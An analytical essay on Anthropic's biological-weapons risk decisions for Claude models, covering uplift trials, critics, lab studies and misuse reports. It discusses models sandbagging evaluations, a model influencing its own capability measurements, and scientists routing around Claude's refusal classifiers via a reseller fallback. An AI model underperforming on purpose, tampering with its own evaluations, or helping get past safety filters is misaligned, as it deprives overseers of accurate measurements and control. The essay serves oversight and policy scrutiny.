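Finding no sandbagging in 1,000 random transcripts suggests a true rate below about 0.3%. That estimate covers only sandbagging that another Claude model would notice, and the sample also included evaluations outside biology. Anthropic calls the check lightweight and says that subtle sandbagging, which the model never mentions in its reasoning, "could easily go undetected". It thinks current models are unlikely to do this consistently without sometimes revealing it, but is less confident about future models.

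Sandbagging seems unlikely to have disguised a model that belonged below Anthropic's line of 1.8 critical failures, although the transcript check alone could not rule this out. It would have had to add nearly five failures to the average protocol while the experts were questioning the model and could check its answers online. A little unhelpfulness could, however, explain why people using Opus 4.6 averaged one more critical failure than people using Opus 4.5.

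### Whether doubled performance is substantial uplift

CBRN-4 is about "substantial" uplift, and Mowshowitz pointed out that some people would call a doubled score substantial. He did not find it very comforting that none of the plans would have worked from start to finish.

Anthropic's best reply is that the threshold concerns weapons programmes, not marks on a rubric. A score can double and still be low. If an expert's plan would fail with or without the model's help, the programme has gained nothing it can use, at least from that plan.

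But substantial acceleration of an existing process also counts under CBRN-4, and the two trials mainly concern new designs and technical barriers. Both gave participants a fixed amount of time and graded what they produced, so neither measured how much faster a competent team would reach the same result. Speed was the quality the red-teamers praised. Acceleration is therefore the part of the definition for which Anthropic published the least evidence, and Mowshowitz's objection is strong on this point.

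He was harsher about the threat model. Anthropic still described its work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary, in the same words it had used in November, and he called this "flat out unacceptable" and close to a violation of the company's own policy. But a private company can't easily find out what holds back a state weapons programme, and a precise threshold invented without that knowledge would have looked more rigorous without being so. This difficulty is a weaker excuse for relying on an imperfect threat model than for having one. Anthropic could have said that it did not know enough to rule the threshold out, and treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed it, as its policy provided.

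Mowshowitz also noticed that in longer test conversations, the model withheld help with biological weapons 88% of the time, down from 96%, and that Anthropic did not comment on the drop. The drop has more to do with the public model's safeguards than with its underlying ability, and ASL-3 does not rely on refusals alone. But the other safeguards matter more when a model is more capable in biology and refuses less often.

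### Who should judge

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected to who did the evaluating. Anthropic had disclosed that it used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A misaligned model could have used that access to influence the measurements of its abilities. Wildeford credited the company for publishing this but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He wanted independent evaluators with real authority, including some with security clearance to see intelligence on biological threats.

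Anthropic acknowledged the risk but did not consider it significant for Opus 4.6, because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent dangerous goals. The CBRN decision was also less exposed to it than other decisions, because it relied on experts' judgements and trials with human participants, where bugs in evaluation code matter less than in automated benchmarks. Wildeford's proposal for cleared evaluators is harder to answer, because it addresses a gap in knowledge that Anthropic acknowledges. CAISI is the nearest existing equivalent, but it had only a week to test the model, and Anthropic still made the decision.

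Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. He worried that Anthropic was "marking their own homework" and that evaluations were becoming less rigorous as the thresholds became more serious. Some of his criticism applies only to AI R&D-4, where Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees and he saw potential for groupthink. In biology, outside firms and experts designed and judged much of the work, but Anthropic's executives still decided what the results meant, and the company had just changed the threshold in the protocol trial. Ó hÉigeartaigh blamed competition between developers for much of this and warned against punishing only the company that discloses the most.

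### Later models

Anthropic had written that it expected later models to be harder to rule out, and Mowshowitz doubted that its procedures would stop a release of Opus 5 if that release were a mistake. In its published decisions up to October 2026, however, Anthropic has continued to place its models below CB-2, the successor to CBRN-4. In May, it judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. After rewording CB-2 that month, it wrote in a risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new definition, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That finding would have been much harder to reconcile with the earlier wording, "significantly help". Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 after automated tests and tests with people,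 which outsiders examined in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic (2026) reports the same decision on its Transparency Hub for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, released in September, and for Haiku 5.5, released in October. It judged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 largely by comparing them with stronger models, and it tested Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risks with automated tests only. Opus 5.5 nevertheless has broader safeguards than Opus 5 had, which also limit access to biology research capabilities that people could use for good or harm.

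## Laboratory trials, observed misuse and outside reviews

Both of Anthropic's uplift trials of Opus 4.6 ended with experts grading documents. The trials did not measure how much a better document helps someone in a laboratory, and the main public trial that did involved beginners and older models.

### Novices at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

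The five tasks together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The group with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous conversations. For nearly all of the trial, the strongest Claude model available was Opus 4.

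The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2% of their group), compared with five people without it (6.6%).

This result is less informative than it seems because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

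The other measures favor the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to well over a doubling.

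In Anthropic's protocol trial, people with doctorates who used Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as their control group. That is higher than 1.4 but well inside the interval around it, and the people and tasks were different. The two figures therefore don't show that models help less with lab work than with writing protocols.

The participants' conversations with the models are better evidence of a gap. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants who used the models requested their first materials sooner than the control group, but chose the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Models of that generation already outscored experts on virology questions, but this helped beginners surprisingly little in the lab.

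But choosing the right sequence depends on explicit knowledge, and a better model could get it right without any improvement in people's lab skills. Opus 4.6 had already improved sharply on Anthropic's computational biology tasks, which also involve sequence analysis. The poor completion rate in the 2025 trial may therefore soon be out of date, at least where bad advice held people back.

More than half of the control group managed to grow cells with no teacher and no AI. The researchers had expected this to be harder because they thought it depended heavily on tacit knowledge. The result fits Anthropic's small 2024 pilot, in which both groups also did surprisingly well.

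In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. A single success in chemistry is weak evidence about virology, and a case study of someone who succeeded leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Still, together with the cell-growing result, this case is a reason not to count on tacit knowledge as the main protection.

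### From novices to expert teams

This evidence does not establish what an expert team in a state programme could do with Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question, while experts can do both. If so, a trial with novices understates what a model offers experts. But experts also need less help, and the trial has no expert group to show which effect is larger. The researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

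The novices also had the feedback that Anthropic's protocol trial lacked. They could attempt each task as often as they liked, and they got DNA sequencing results within a day. A written trial counts errors that people might find and fix at the bench and misses the ways a sound protocol can still fail there, so it could underestimate or overestimate what people can do in the lab.

A year earlier, after the release of Opus 4, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research institute Epoch AI examined the published biology tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025). Like Anthropic, they treated low scores as more informative than high ones. Most public question sets had already saturated.

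They also found that companies disclosed too little about their other tests for outsiders to judge them. In one of Anthropic's trials of Opus 4, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the control group's score of 25%, or 125%. That might make sense if the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic hadn't said whether it did.

According to Ho and Berg, two objections from sceptics remained largely untested: making a weapon takes hands-on skill, and it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They were writing about amateurs, and still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution. Neither objection is very reassuring about CBRN-4, because a state programme already has the skills and the laboratories. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, so their trial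 did not test the difficulty of acquiring one. This is a limitation in a study of amateurs, but it makes the setting slightly more like a state programme's.

### State-linked scientists using Claude

Seven months after admitting how little it knew about threat actors, Anthropic published some direct evidence in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

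The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project involved gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means altering the virus to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. Some of the scientists had ties to military institutions. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. The developer later had Claude write much of the code for rerouting biology questions, describing the task as reducing excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

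Another researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The research group probably had the virus in its laboratory. Because classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic counts among its weakest models. Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help, along with some data analysis and study design.

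The third case bears most on expert teams. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory, on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics, and took about an hour. Anthropic's classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins and venoms. In one, a researcher working for a national programme asked Claude to keep the identities of the agents vague in progress reports.

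These cases show that scientists with state backing, and sometimes with military links, want American models enough to hide their locations, and that they can get access through a reseller without stealing a model's weights. The cases don't establish that any of this work belonged to a weapons programme. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge can help develop vaccines, and that scientists in the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme often didn't know its purpose.

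The cases are a weak measure of uplift because they have no control group, and nobody graded the grant application or recorded how long the applicant would have taken alone. Anthropic chose the cases from those it had noticed, and outsiders cannot check its interpretation of them. They do suggest that an expert might want a model mostly for literature review, planning, analysis, drafting and code. That is close to what red-teamers had praised in Opus 4.6, and it is mainly relevant to the part of CBRN-4 about acceleration.

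In the same publication, Anthropic writes that models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. It doesn't say which of these groups includes Opus 4.6.

Anthropic might also have missed misuse when it occurred. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The same fault switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations for review. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another Claude model, had staff read the ones that still looked suspicious, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The fault was still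 present when the company released Opus 4.6 and when it published its first Risk Report, which did not cover these platforms.

### The February report on novel weapons

In that first Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low for two reasons. A catastrophe would require someone to mount a well-resourced, illegal effort to design an unprecedented weapon, succeed, and then release it. Anthropic considered each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It also argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet substantially help such an effort.

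Much depends on that last judgement, because Anthropic had aimed its classifiers at known weapons and not extended them to every use that might help with novel ones. Extending them could block much beneficial biology, and the company was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would justify that loss.

Two details in the report weaken the evidence a little further. Some graders in the creative biology trial found some plans concerning, though no plan concerned all of them. The system card's summary makes this result sound less worrying. Anthropic also notes that it had removed some data from the model's training to reduce dangerous abilities, and that a sophisticated actor with the weights could plausibly reverse this with further training. Participants in the uplift trials used a model without refusals, but it had presumably still been trained without that data. The trials may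 therefore understate what a state could get from a stolen copy, though nobody has published an estimate of the difference.

The report also appears to contain a mistake. Its table lists an average of 5.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6 in the protocol trial, but the system card lists 6.6 for that model and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. The table also describes the red-teaming as two days of conversation with one expert, which matches the exercise for Opus 4.5, but then reports the findings of the larger panel for Opus 4.6. Someone probably updated an older table and missed a few entries. The error affects the most important number in the case, though the conclusion would stand because both figures are far above the threshold of 1.8.

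### Who has checked the reasoning

An outside reviewer who had the system card might have caught that error. The February report's outside review covered a different section, in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from automated research and development was very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some non-public material and concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support this claim. The finding doesn't carry over to biology, where the evidence is of a different kind, but it shows that a competent outsider can find Anthropic's reasoning insufficient.

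The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review for the August Risk Report but did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought it should at least request one next time. In August, Anthropic also raised one of its February ratings from very low to low because of the contractor platforms, The Next Web reports. This was presumably the rating for known weapons, since the one for novel weapons was already low.

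The outside reviewers who examined the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2. Working only from public evidence, they objected to how the company had reached that conclusion. Most of the case depended on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the model's resources, so more resources might have raised the model's score. They were most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no third-party testing for chemical and biological weapons, although it had let third parties test a version of the model for other dangers, such as autonomy.

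Opus 4.6 fared slightly better on that last point because of CAISI's unpublished test. The September reviewers asked for at least an assessment in which the assessor sees all the non-public data behind a decision, puts follow-up questions to the company and publishes a conclusion. SecureBio, which wrote some of Anthropic's biology questions, has described this kind of assessment in its report on a recent Anthropic risk report.

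SecureBio has the expertise for this, but it also does business with the companies it would assess. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead the organisation and its AI team, write in *SecureBio AI* (2026) that it licenses its tests to several frontier developers and has supplied them with material for filtering training data. SecureBio says that it discloses its funding and the access it had to a model, and never accepts money that depends on the result. Those rules are sensible, and it would be hard to find people who know this field well and have never worked with the developers. Mueller and Donoughe call the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question, and say the hardest thing to measure is how much a model helps people who are already experts.
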